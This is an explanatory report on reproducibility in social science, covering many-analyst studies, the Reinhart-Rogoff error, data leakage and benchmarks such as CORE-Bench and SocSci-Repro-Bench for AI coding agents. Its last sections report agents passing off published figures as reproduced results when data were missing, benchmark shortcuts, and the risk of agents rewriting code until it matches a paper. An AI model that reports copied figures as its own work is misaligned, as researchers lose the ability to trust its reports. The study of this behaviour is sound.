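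Journal rules probably make data more available. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals that required neither sharing nor checks, and for 66% or more in journals that required either. Required sharing may explain much of the lead of economics and political science. However, Miske and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and journals with strict rules may attract more careful authors. Such rules have spread since the papers SCORE studied were published. Among the 62 journals, the share requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025, and the share checking reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%.

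### Cleaning and exclusions

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers more recent papers. It summarises 67 reports on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The study was run by the Institute for Replication, a network that organises reanalyses of published research. Results were fully reproducible from the final dataset in 58.2% of the reports, but from the raw data in only 28.4%. In more than a third, results could not be reproduced from the raw data at all.

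An earlier study of the same journal, *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges at psychological science* (2020), covered 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 whose authors had earned a badge for sharing data. Only nine (36%) were reproducible without the authors' help, and another six were reproducible with it. The two studies used different criteria, and 25 articles is a small sample, so the rise from 36% to 58.2% is weak evidence of improvement.

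Suppose the night-poster team's raw data covered 1,240 accounts. The team removed 40 duplicates, 50 accounts that looked automated, 60 that gave no location and 90 that had posted fewer than ten times. That left a final dataset of the 1,000 users in the article. If the team deposits only that dataset and the script that compares the users' anger scores, anyone can rerun the script and get the same 3-point gap. But they can't find out how the team identified automated accounts, or whether the gap would remain if the minimum were five posts. They may not even learn that the team removed 240 accounts.

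The same goes for decisions that change values without removing anyone. The team may have capped extreme anger scores, filled in missing ages, or averaged several posts into one score per user. The final file contains only the resulting numbers.

Brodeur and colleagues found that analysis scripts were fully available in 70.1% of cases, but cleaning scripts and raw data in only 46.3% each. Many authors had preregistered their studies. More than 90% of the plans named the statistical model and the rules for excluding participants, but fewer than half described how the authors would clean the data. Of 50 preregistered articles, 42 departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the departures.

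The teams also found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in 42 of the 67 reports. The problems were minor in 25 of those. In the other 17, about a quarter of all the reports, at least one problem could have affected an estimate, its significance or its interpretation. That is a high share for a leading journal whose authors knew that others might look at their files, though it does not mean that a quarter of the conclusions were wrong.

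Of the 16 packages with a clear instruction file, 14 were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with 14 of the 29 with an unclear file and 11 of the 22 with none. Brodeur and colleagues warn that clear instructions may just be a sign of an organised author. AI systems can now rerun such packages in bulk, but they can't recover an exclusion rule that nobody wrote down.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

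The best-known error of this kind concerned government debt. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They reported that economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average when public debt was above 90% of GDP, and that average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% at lower levels of debt. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for cuts to public spending.

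Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the averages for a course assignment and could not. The article did not contain enough detail to explain why. Reinhart then sent Herndon the working spreadsheet. In 2013, Herndon and two of the university's economists, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published what they found in it.

The formula for the average should have covered 20 rows, one per country, but it covered only 15. It left out the first five countries alphabetically: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Seven of the remaining countries had years with debt above 90%.

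| Country | Years above 90% in the calculation | Average growth in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |

Adding up the last column and dividing by seven gives −0.1%, the published figure. Belgium's growth averaged 2.6% over its 25 years of high debt. Correcting the formula to include Belgium raises the average to about 0.3%.

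The famous spreadsheet mistake accounts for only a small part of the problem. The treatment of New Zealand's data distorted the result much more. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged within each country before averaging across countries, so New Zealand's single year, 1951, counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19. New Zealand had also had high debt from 1946 to 1949, but the calculation omitted those years, along with early postwar years for Australia and Canada. Including New Zealand's missing years changes its average growth from −7.9% to 2.6%. With all the missing data restored, overall average growth is 1.9% if each country counts equally and 2.2% if each year counts equally. Herndon and colleagues preferred the 2.2% figure.

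Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their weighting, and said they had left out the early data because they had not yet vetted it. The weighting was a defensible choice, and with complete data it hardly matters. It mattered in 2010 because the early years were missing, and the article mentioned neither the gap nor its effect. In Herndon and colleagues' figures, growth no longer dropped suddenly below zero when debt passed 90% of GDP, though it was still about a percentage point lower than just below that level. Economists continued to argue about whether debt slows growth or slow growth builds up debt.

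Herndon and colleagues found the problem because they could open the spreadsheet and see which cells the formula covered and which years were blank. A script is worth reading the same way, especially the lines that determine which records are included.

### Containers and data leakage

Computational social scientists often have a lot of code, and it depends on other people's software. The Fragile Families Challenge was an early attempt to deal with both problems for a whole set of papers. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on about 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in the most predictable outcomes, and did little better than a simple regression with four variables.

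The journal *Socius* published 12 articles about the Challenge. *Successes and Struggles with Computational Reproducibility* (2019) describes how David Liu and Salganik tried to make each one rerun from the raw data. They mainly used software containers, which package the analysis code with the exact versions of the programs it needs so that it runs the same way on another machine. They ran the containers on rented cloud computers, so readers without a powerful machine could do the same. Containers would have protected many of the quanteda examples that stopped working after an update. But a container cannot include data that researchers have no right to share. The Fragile Families records were too sensitive to post, so anyone who wanted to rerun the articles still had to apply for the data.

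Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model to one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set. If information about the test set gets into the training, the model will look more accurate than it is, an error known as data leakage. In the Challenge, the organisers kept the test outcomes to themselves, so no team could train on them by accident. Ordinary machine-learning studies lack this safeguard.

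Leakage is easy to cause when one person holds all the data. Suppose an analyst trains a model to tell from a post's text whether its author is a night poster, and splits the posts at random between the training and test sets. Most authors will have posts in both, so the model can learn to recognise authors by their favourite phrases and recall which group each one belongs to. If it recognises the author of 60% of the test posts and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%). On new users its accuracy would be 50%, because it has learned nothing about night posters in general. Putting all of an author's posts in the same set prevents this.

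Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, showed in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) that leakage was widespread. They collected reviews from 17 fields in which other researchers had found it, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies that predicted civil wars. Four prominent papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old standard method, but all four had leakage. In one, missing values had been filled in using the training and test data together, and two of the others reused the resulting dataset. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

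To find such an error, someone has to read the code and check what information would have been available at the time of the prediction. Rerunning the code or using a larger test set would not expose it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a form explaining why each common type of leak is absent from their study. This makes researchers consider the question, but those who have misunderstood how the data were divided will fill in the form incorrectly too.

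### Data that platforms control

Social media studies may be impossible to rerun, even with a perfect container, because the data may no longer be available. From 2021 to 2023, Twitter gave academics free access to up to 10 million tweets a month. After that access ended, journalists reported that the new packages for large users started at $42,000 a month. Also in 2023, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of posts that many researchers had relied on. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement keeps most of the data inside a controlled environment, so researchers can analyse posts there but not put them in a replication package.

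Schoch and colleagues respond to such limits by treating reproducibility as a matter of degree. They rank studies in tiers by how far people outside the original team can verify the result. A study that only its authors can rerun belongs near the bottom, regardless of its code. One aim is to discourage what they call open-washing, where authors take credit for openness without making their results checkable. They also advise researchers to consider other data sources and to think about reproducibility before collecting data. This advice is sensible for new projects but can't help the decade of Twitter research already done.

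The EU's Digital Services Act now also lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, so someone who only wants to check an old article about friendship networks may not qualify. Deleted posts will be missing from any new collection.

Access to a platform's data does not guarantee that the data are right. *Trust in data* (Bishop, 2026) gives the example of a study in another field that measured how new the ideas in American medical research were by dating the words and phrases in published papers. Rerunning the code can confirm the dates, but not that a word's age is a good measure of an idea's age.

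In a more serious example, Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users interacted with web links, through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published about its most viewed content and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. Researchers had been analysing the data for more than a year in the belief that it included everyone. Because Facebook had left these users out before sharing the data, even a complete record of the researchers' own cleaning and analysis would not have revealed the omission.

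## Experiments in which many research teams analyse the same data

In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent teams the same dataset and hypothesis, and each team decides how to test it. Sampling error can't explain differences between their answers, because every team has the same sample. A replication, by contrast, changes the participants, the team and often the materials, so a different result could come from any of them.

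Teams analysing the same data may get different results because they make different defensible choices, interpret the question differently, or make mistakes. The organisers can't tell which team is right, since they don't know the true answer either. But they can see which choices real analysts make, which a researcher running a multiverse analysis has to guess.

### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. Two people who did not know the research question used photographs to rate the skin tone of 1,586 of these players on a five-point scale. For each of 146,028 player–referee pairs, the dataset gave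 the number of matches in which the two had met and the number of red cards the referee had given the player.

The organisers compared the results as odds ratios. The odds of a red card are the probability of receiving one divided by the probability of not receiving one, and the ratio divides the odds for players with the darkest skin by the odds for those with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the lightest-skinned players received 40 red cards per 10,000 appearances, the darkest-skinned players would receive about 36 under the lowest estimate (0.89), 52 under the median (1.31) and 116 under the highest (2.93). Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference.

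Five of the 29 results show why that split of 20 to 9 is a poor measure of disagreement:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| Multilevel and logistic regression | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Logistic regression with clustered errors | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
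| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

Two of these teams got the same odds ratio, but it was statistically significant in only one team's analysis. The largest estimate was not significant, while an estimate of 1.03 was. Of the 29 teams' estimates, 19 lay between 1.2 and 1.5, so most teams roughly agreed on the size of the difference. But seven were below 1.2, and a reader who saw only one of those might have concluded that skin tone hardly mattered.

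Every team took account of the number of matches, but beyond that they used 21 different combinations of control variables. One dispute was over whether to control for a player's club and league, since the dataset gave only the current ones but the red cards came from whole careers. After one team leader noticed that these controls might explain some of the non-significant results, the organisers asked ten teams to rerun their models without the controls and let the teams revise their final answers. The teams had also commented on one another's methods before the second round of analysis. The published results still varied after all this discussion, and Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the variation by the analysts' expertise, prior beliefs or peer ratings of the analyses.

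### The immigration study

A long-standing hypothesis in social science is that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The usual reasoning is that voters are less willing to pay for benefits when they see some of the recipients as outsiders. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser used a version of this argument to explain why North America and Europe have such different social security systems.

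In 2014 the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan published *Does Immigration Undermine Public Support for Social Policy?*, which became one of the most cited papers on the subject. They used the 1996 and 2006 waves of the International Social Survey Program, which asks people in many countries the same questions, and found little evidence that immigration undermines this support.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave the same data and hypothesis to 73 teams with 161 researchers. The outcome is measured by answers to six survey questions about what the government should do on jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, housing and income redistribution. The organisers supplied up to five waves of answers from 31 countries, from 1985 to 2016. For each country and year, they also supplied the stock of immigrants (their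 share of the population) and the flow (the net change in that stock). Later experiments have given the same task to AI agents.

The teams first reproduced Brady and Finnigan's results on part of the data. Each team then designed what it considered the ideal test, submitted the plan, ran the test and reported its estimates. Finally, it stated whether it considered the hypothesis supported, rejected or not testable with these data. The organisers promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a striking result. Most participants were experienced, and 83% had taught courses on data analysis.

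One team decided that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's models failed to produce estimates. The remaining 71 teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. Most teams submitted at least 12 models, because they analysed each of the six questions with each measure of immigration. With every team weighted equally, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The rest were not significant. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for the stock and flow measures, which made 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable in 12.

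The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded. If three of a team's 12 estimates are significantly negative, one analyst may see partial support and another may see a hypothesis that failed nine of 12 tests. The organisers had not set a rule, ideally fixed in advance, for which estimates count as support.

### How 95.2% of the variation stayed unexplained

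Breznau and colleagues expected to find which choices caused the disagreement. They listed 166 decisions in the teams' models, such as which countries to include and which type of regression to use, and tested how well the 107 that at least three teams had made predicted the estimates. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. A small experiment within the study accounted for about 1%, and the other 95.2% was unexplained. The unexplained share was 82.4% for differences between teams, as opposed to differences among one team's own models.

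The data and code together determine an estimate, so a complete description of every decision would explain essentially all of the variance. The unexplained 95.2% is therefore variance that the list of decisions, and the statistical model built on it, did not capture, rather than random noise. Breznau and colleagues attribute it to many small choices, some so minor that analysts do not notice making them.

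Another possible reason is that the effect of one choice depends on the others. Suppose the teams made only two choices and got these estimates:

| | All countries | Rich countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of immigrants | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Flow of immigrants | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The average in the stock measure's row is zero, so knowing that a team used that measure does not help to predict its estimate. The same is true of the flow measure and of either set of countries. Each choice alone explains 0% of the variance, but the two together explain 100%. Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of decisions, and this did not help to explain the teams' estimates. However, they had only 87 cases for comparing teams, so they could include no more than seven pairs at once and could not test combinations of three or more choices. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of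 research findings*, cite a later simulation based on the same experiment, in which no single choice explained much but combinations of choices explained much of the meaningful variation.

The variance also overstates how far apart the teams typically were, because squaring the distances gives a few extreme estimates a lot of weight. Figures from Borjas and Breznau imply that the middle 80% of the estimates spanned only about 0.12 on a standardised scale, where a value of 1 would mean that support for a policy rises by one standard deviation when immigration rises by one standard deviation. Most estimates were therefore fairly close to zero. The low explained share is more worrying for anyone who relies on a paper's methods section, because knowing the survey question, the countries and the type of regression would hardly have helped a reader predict what a team found.

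### Researchers' views on immigration

Before starting, participants said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 study found no significant relationship between these views and the results. Borjas and Breznau argue that its method could not have found one, because it adjusted for the teams' specifications. If researchers' views influence which specification they choose, and the specification determines the estimate, then comparing teams with similar specifications hides that influence.

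They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. Among the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams. The two groups' average estimates were much closer, at −0.019 and 0.014 respectively. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size widened the gap between the averages to a significant 0.085 (p = 0.008). Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of that gap, including whether to measure the stock or the flow and whether to use all the countries. Other participants rated the methods without seeing the results and gave the moderate teams the highest marks.

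Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced this result but found that it depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the disciplines. The coding put each of four teams in a category of its own. Because the regression had a separate term for each category, it fit these teams' averages exactly, so the teams had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Their 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant.

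According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 specifications and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold of p < 0.10. Each side thus had a multiverse analysis supporting its position, and the answer depended on which specifications each side thought reasonable.

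Breznau and Borjas (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that nothing needs correcting. They add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and never found one robust, which they take as a sign of bias. Even if the critics are biased, that doesn't affect how the four teams should be treated. An effect that appears only after adjustment, and disappears when the four teams are counted, is weak evidence that politics shaped the results. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out an influence.

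### SCORE's reanalysis of 100 papers

The organisers of many-analyst studies may pick questions on which they expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), which was part of SCORE, avoided this by sampling 100 papers published across these fields between 2009 and 2018. For each paper, at least five analysts each tested the same claim on the original data and reported one main result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

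To compare the estimates, the team converted them to Cohen's d where possible. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. If the anger scores in the night-poster study have a standard deviation of 20, the 3-point gap gives a d of 0.15.

| Measure of agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
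| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Papers on which every analyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |

For the night posters, an estimate within 0.05 of the original would mean a gap of 2 to 4 points. The wider band would run from −1 to 7 points, which includes a small difference in the opposite direction. Even so, 43% of the reanalyses fell outside the wider band. Analysts agreed much more about whether there was an effect than about its size.

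If each analyst had the same 74% chance of supporting the original conclusion for every paper, all five would support it for only about 22% of papers. In fact, all five did so for 34%, which suggests that some claims are supported by almost any reasonable analysis while others depend much more on how the data are analysed. For 80 of the 100 papers, more than half of the analysts supported the original conclusion.

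All the analysts confirmed the original claim for nearly half of the experiments but for less than a third of the observational studies. This makes sense, because random assignment reduces the need to adjust for differences between groups. Neither larger samples nor greater self-rated expertise brought more agreement. The median effect fell from 0.43 in the original papers to 0.35 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original authors leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts towards small ones.

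The sample excluded papers whose data were unavailable or whose results the team could not reproduce beforehand, so agreement may be lower in the literature as a whole. The analysts also had the original article, which may have led some to use similar methods and others to try something different.

### Whether the teams were answering different questions

Some of the disagreement may arise because teams tested different hypotheses. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration study covered several hypotheses, since it had six outcomes and more than one measure of immigration. A rise in immigration could reduce support for public housing but leave support for pensions unchanged, so two teams that each reported one of these results would not be contradicting each other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that the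 design imitates a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but in making it Breznau and Rinke concede that some of the measured variation comes from the vagueness of the hypothesis.

Auspurg and Brüderl made the same objection to the football study in 2021 and tested it by reanalysing the data. They found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports. Some teams wanted to know whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, whatever the reason. Most wanted to know whether referees treat such players differently when everything else is equal. A third group looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a fourth tried unusual methods to add variety.

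These questions require different control variables. Suppose darker-skinned players more often play in defence, where players commit more serious fouls. A team that asks whether there is any difference in red cards should leave position out of its model, while a team that asks whether referees are biased should include it. Neither should adjust for goals scored, although six teams did. A red card removes a player from the match and brings a suspension, which reduces his chances to score. Adjusting for a consequence of red cards can distort the comparison.

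Auspurg and Brüderl then settled on one question, whether referees were biased, and ran hundreds of specifications they considered reasonable. The estimates varied much less than those of the 29 teams. This is good evidence that the vagueness of the original question widened the spread, but it does not show by how much. Auspurg and Brüderl could not reliably sort the teams by the question each had tried to answer, so they could not compare the spread within those groups with the spread between them. They also chose the specifications themselves, and 29 teams given the same precise question might have made choices that Auspurg and Brüderl did not think of.

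In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), the economist Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues asked 146 teams to estimate the effect on full-time employment of eligibility for DACA, an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table gives the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results.

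| Round | Spread of estimates | Spread of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Teams choose the design | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 people |
| Organisers prescribe the design | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 people |
| Organisers also supply cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points | Almost none |

Giving the teams a research design that specified which groups to compare did not make their estimates converge. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute this largely to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. The spread narrowed only when the teams also started from the same cleaned data, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises during data cleaning, the stage that articles describe least. Even with the same question, design and data, the middle half of the estimates spanned 2.4 percentage points.

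A fixed estimand therefore removes only some of the choices. The night-poster team could define its estimand as the difference in average anger between users who post mostly after midnight, local time, and users who post mostly by day, without adjusting for anything else. That would settle when the night starts, which time zone to use and whether to adjust for sleep. Analysts would still have to decide how to recognise an automated account, which program measures anger best and whether a gap of half a point is enough to call night posters angrier.

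## Benchmark tests of AI agents on published studies

Most tests of AI agents on published social science have been about reproduction, because rerunning a published analysis has a right answer, while nobody can mark the teams' answers in a many-analyst study. If a study's code produces a gap of 3 points from its data, an agent that reports 3 points is right, even if the finding is false. Researchers run these tests as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers.

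### How a reproduction benchmark works

Suppose a benchmark includes the night-poster study. The organisers first run the replication package and record the results. They write a question with one correct answer, such as the difference in average anger to two decimal places. They then copy the package to an isolated computer, where the agent can't reach the answer key. The agent has to install the software, run the code, find the number and save it in a file. A marking program compares that number with the organisers'.

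*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), one of the first tests of this kind, has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. It uses packages from CodeOcean, a website where authors deposit code together with the software it needs, because those packages usually run. Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the right number. At the middle level it gets a file that sets up the software, and at the hardest it gets just the code, the data and a readme file. To get credit, the agent must correctly answer every question about a paper, including at least one that it cannot guess.

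Every package in CORE-Bench works, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would notice a paper that doesn't reproduce. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes such papers. It gives agents 112 social science papers with their packages and asks for a score from 1 (the main findings do not reproduce) to 4 (they reproduce fully). The correct scores come from published reproduction reports by human experts.

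### Scores in 2024 and 2025

The early results were poor. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks in the 2024 preprint, though later papers give the figure as 19%. On REPRO-Bench, the best existing agent gave the correct score for 21.4% of papers, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four possible scores. Hu and colleagues then built their own agent, which reached 36.6%. Giving every paper a 4, the score for full reproduction, would have been correct for 43% of them (48 of 112).

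Much of the trouble was that agents failed to produce a valid score. The best existing agent produced one for only 46.4% of the papers, and a little under half of those scores were correct. Hu and colleagues told their agent to write down a provisional score before starting work. It produced a valid score for 92.9% of papers, but only 39% of those were correct. Their agent scored more papers correctly overall because it answered more often, and there is no sign that it judged papers any better.

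CORE-Bench scores have risen a lot since then. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each solved 38. The old version had 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file left in the package. Few people had noticed these problems while agents were failing most of the tasks.

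### SocSci-Repro-Bench

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, the largest of these tests on social science alone. It uses 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Many of the papers concern misinformation, polarisation or behaviour on social media, and most appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or related journals. The team ran each replication package three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. For example, it dropped one question because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

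This left 221 tasks. In 89, the agent reports a number, and in 87 it interprets a plot, for instance by naming the measure with the highest coefficient. Another ten have no answer because the package lacks the necessary data, so the agent should reply "No Data". Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages. The agents had no web access, and each did the whole benchmark three times with no memory of earlier runs.

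Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent got every task for that paper right. Claude Code reproduced 78.0% of the papers and Codex 35.8%.

The second measure is lower because one mistake is enough to fail a paper. The average paper has about four tasks. If mistakes were independent, Claude Code would get all four right with probability 0.934⁴, or 76%, which is close to its actual rate. The same calculation gives Codex 15%, less than half its actual rate. Codex's mistakes must therefore have clustered in certain papers, which would happen if some packages did not run at all.

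Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, usually because of a small fault in the package:

- Some scripts looked for files in a folder on the author's own computer, such as one under "C:/Users" or "D:/Dropbox".
- One script used a command that newer versions of pandas, a popular Python package for handling data, no longer include.
- Some scripts ran only inside RStudio, the program in which many researchers write R code.
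- Some scripts used functions from a package without loading it first.
- Some needed Stata, a commercial statistics program that the test computer did not have.

Claude Code received the same packages and got every one of them to run.

Codex also gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the tasks it answered. For a researcher this is worse than a missing answer, because a wrong number is harder to notice. Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't help much in identifying the wrong answers. Nadgir and colleagues ran five versions of Codex repeatedly on CORE-Bench and asked for a confidence rating after each task. The agents were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

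The gap between Claude Code and Codex is probably not a fair measure of the two models. Codex scored only 47.2% with the instructions written for Claude Code, so Alizadeh and colleagues gave it longer ones that told it, among other things, to write a new script and to translate Stata code into R. On the corrected CORE-Bench, however, the same version of Codex solved 38 of the 39 tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 36. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of a 31-point lead for Claude Code. The packages in CORE-Bench are tidier, and Codex may have handled untidy ones badly under the setup Alizadeh and colleagues used.

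### Repairing broken code

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, cite a study in which about 74% of the R scripts in shared replication datasets failed to run on a clean computer. To measure how well AI can repair such code, they took the working code of five R studies and damaged copies of it in 130 different ways. They counted a repair as successful only if the output matched the original.

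The study compared two ways of using a language model to fix broken scripts. In the first, the model received the script and the error message and returned a new version, up to five times. In the second, an agent worked directly in the folder. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-Coder, used in both ways. The column for the model alone shows results with the fullest instructions, which included the article and the supporting scripts.

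| What was broken | Model alone | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths, missing packages, simple typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Missing variables or small pieces of code, often with the faults above | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing functions or whole blocks of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The same model did far better when it could explore the folder, and better in one agent program than in the other. Nadgir and colleagues found an even larger difference between agent programs on CORE-Bench, where GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but 51% in an older program. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and its agent program together.

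Fixing a file path doesn't change the analysis, but repairs in the bottom row, such as replacing a missing block of code, require working out what the original code did, and there may be several defensible ways to write the replacement. Shah and colleagues could check repairs against the original output. Someone with a package that is actually broken has only the numbers in the article. If an agent keeps rewriting the code until it produces those numbers, the match is no longer evidence that the original analysis produced them.

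The agents in this experiment could have done something similar, because the correct outputs were stored in the same container as the broken code. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had read the correct outputs before finishing its repair. They recommend storing the outputs separately from the code in future.

### Whether the agents remembered the papers

A language model's training text may include the papers in a benchmark, so an agent could give the right answer from memory. Alizadeh and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

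They first compared papers published before and after each model's training data ended, since memory should have helped only with the older ones. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for the older papers and 96.2% for the newer ones, and Codex's two figures were also nearly equal. But only eight of the 54 papers came out after Claude Code's cutoff of April 2025, so a small advantage from memory could have gone unnoticed.

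They then asked the agents to identify each paper from its anonymised code and data. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for six of the 54 papers, and Codex did so for none. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correct answers, though an agent might remember a result without being able to name its source.

Alizadeh and colleagues' last comparison is harder to interpret. They ran Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, whose packages include titles and authors' names. Both agents got every task right. After they removed the names, Claude Code got 88.9% of tasks right and Codex 76.5%. The researchers conclude that the agents had been using the names to retrieve answers. That is possible, but the share of tasks for which Codex produced no answer also rose, from zero to 16.7%. Removing names shouldn't by itself stop code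 from running. The editing may have damaged some packages, or the agents may not have needed to run the code before. The results don't show which happened.

### What happened when agents could read the paper

In the main test, the agents had only the code and data. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with the published article in the folder, as a journal or a sceptical colleague would probably do when checking a study. In a third version, the agents had the article and a message from the "principal investigator" with instructions to explore alternative defensible approaches and choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

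| What the agent had | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, ten tasks without data | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, ten tasks without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and article | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, article and message | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose slightly when the agents could read the article, but on the ten tasks that were impossible to reproduce, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%. One of these tasks comes from a study of people who cheat on online surveys by looking up the answers. The study had a German and an American sample, but the package contains only the German data. The task is to report what share of the American sample cheated, or to answer "No Data" if the data are missing. An agent can tell from the package alone that the American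 data are missing, but if it also has the article, it can find the published percentage. In cases like this, the agents often reported the published figure as if they had reproduced it.

The 63.3% is imprecise because it comes from only ten tasks. Over three runs, Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts. But without the article, neither agent made this mistake in 30 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain Claude Code's drop. The evidence for Codex is weaker because it made only three such mistakes.

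The other 211 tasks can't reveal this behaviour. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that matched the published ones, so an agent that copies the answer from the article gets full marks. The article may have raised overall accuracy slightly by helping the agents navigate the package, which would be consistent with Codex leaving fewer tasks unanswered. The agents may also have copied more answers, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

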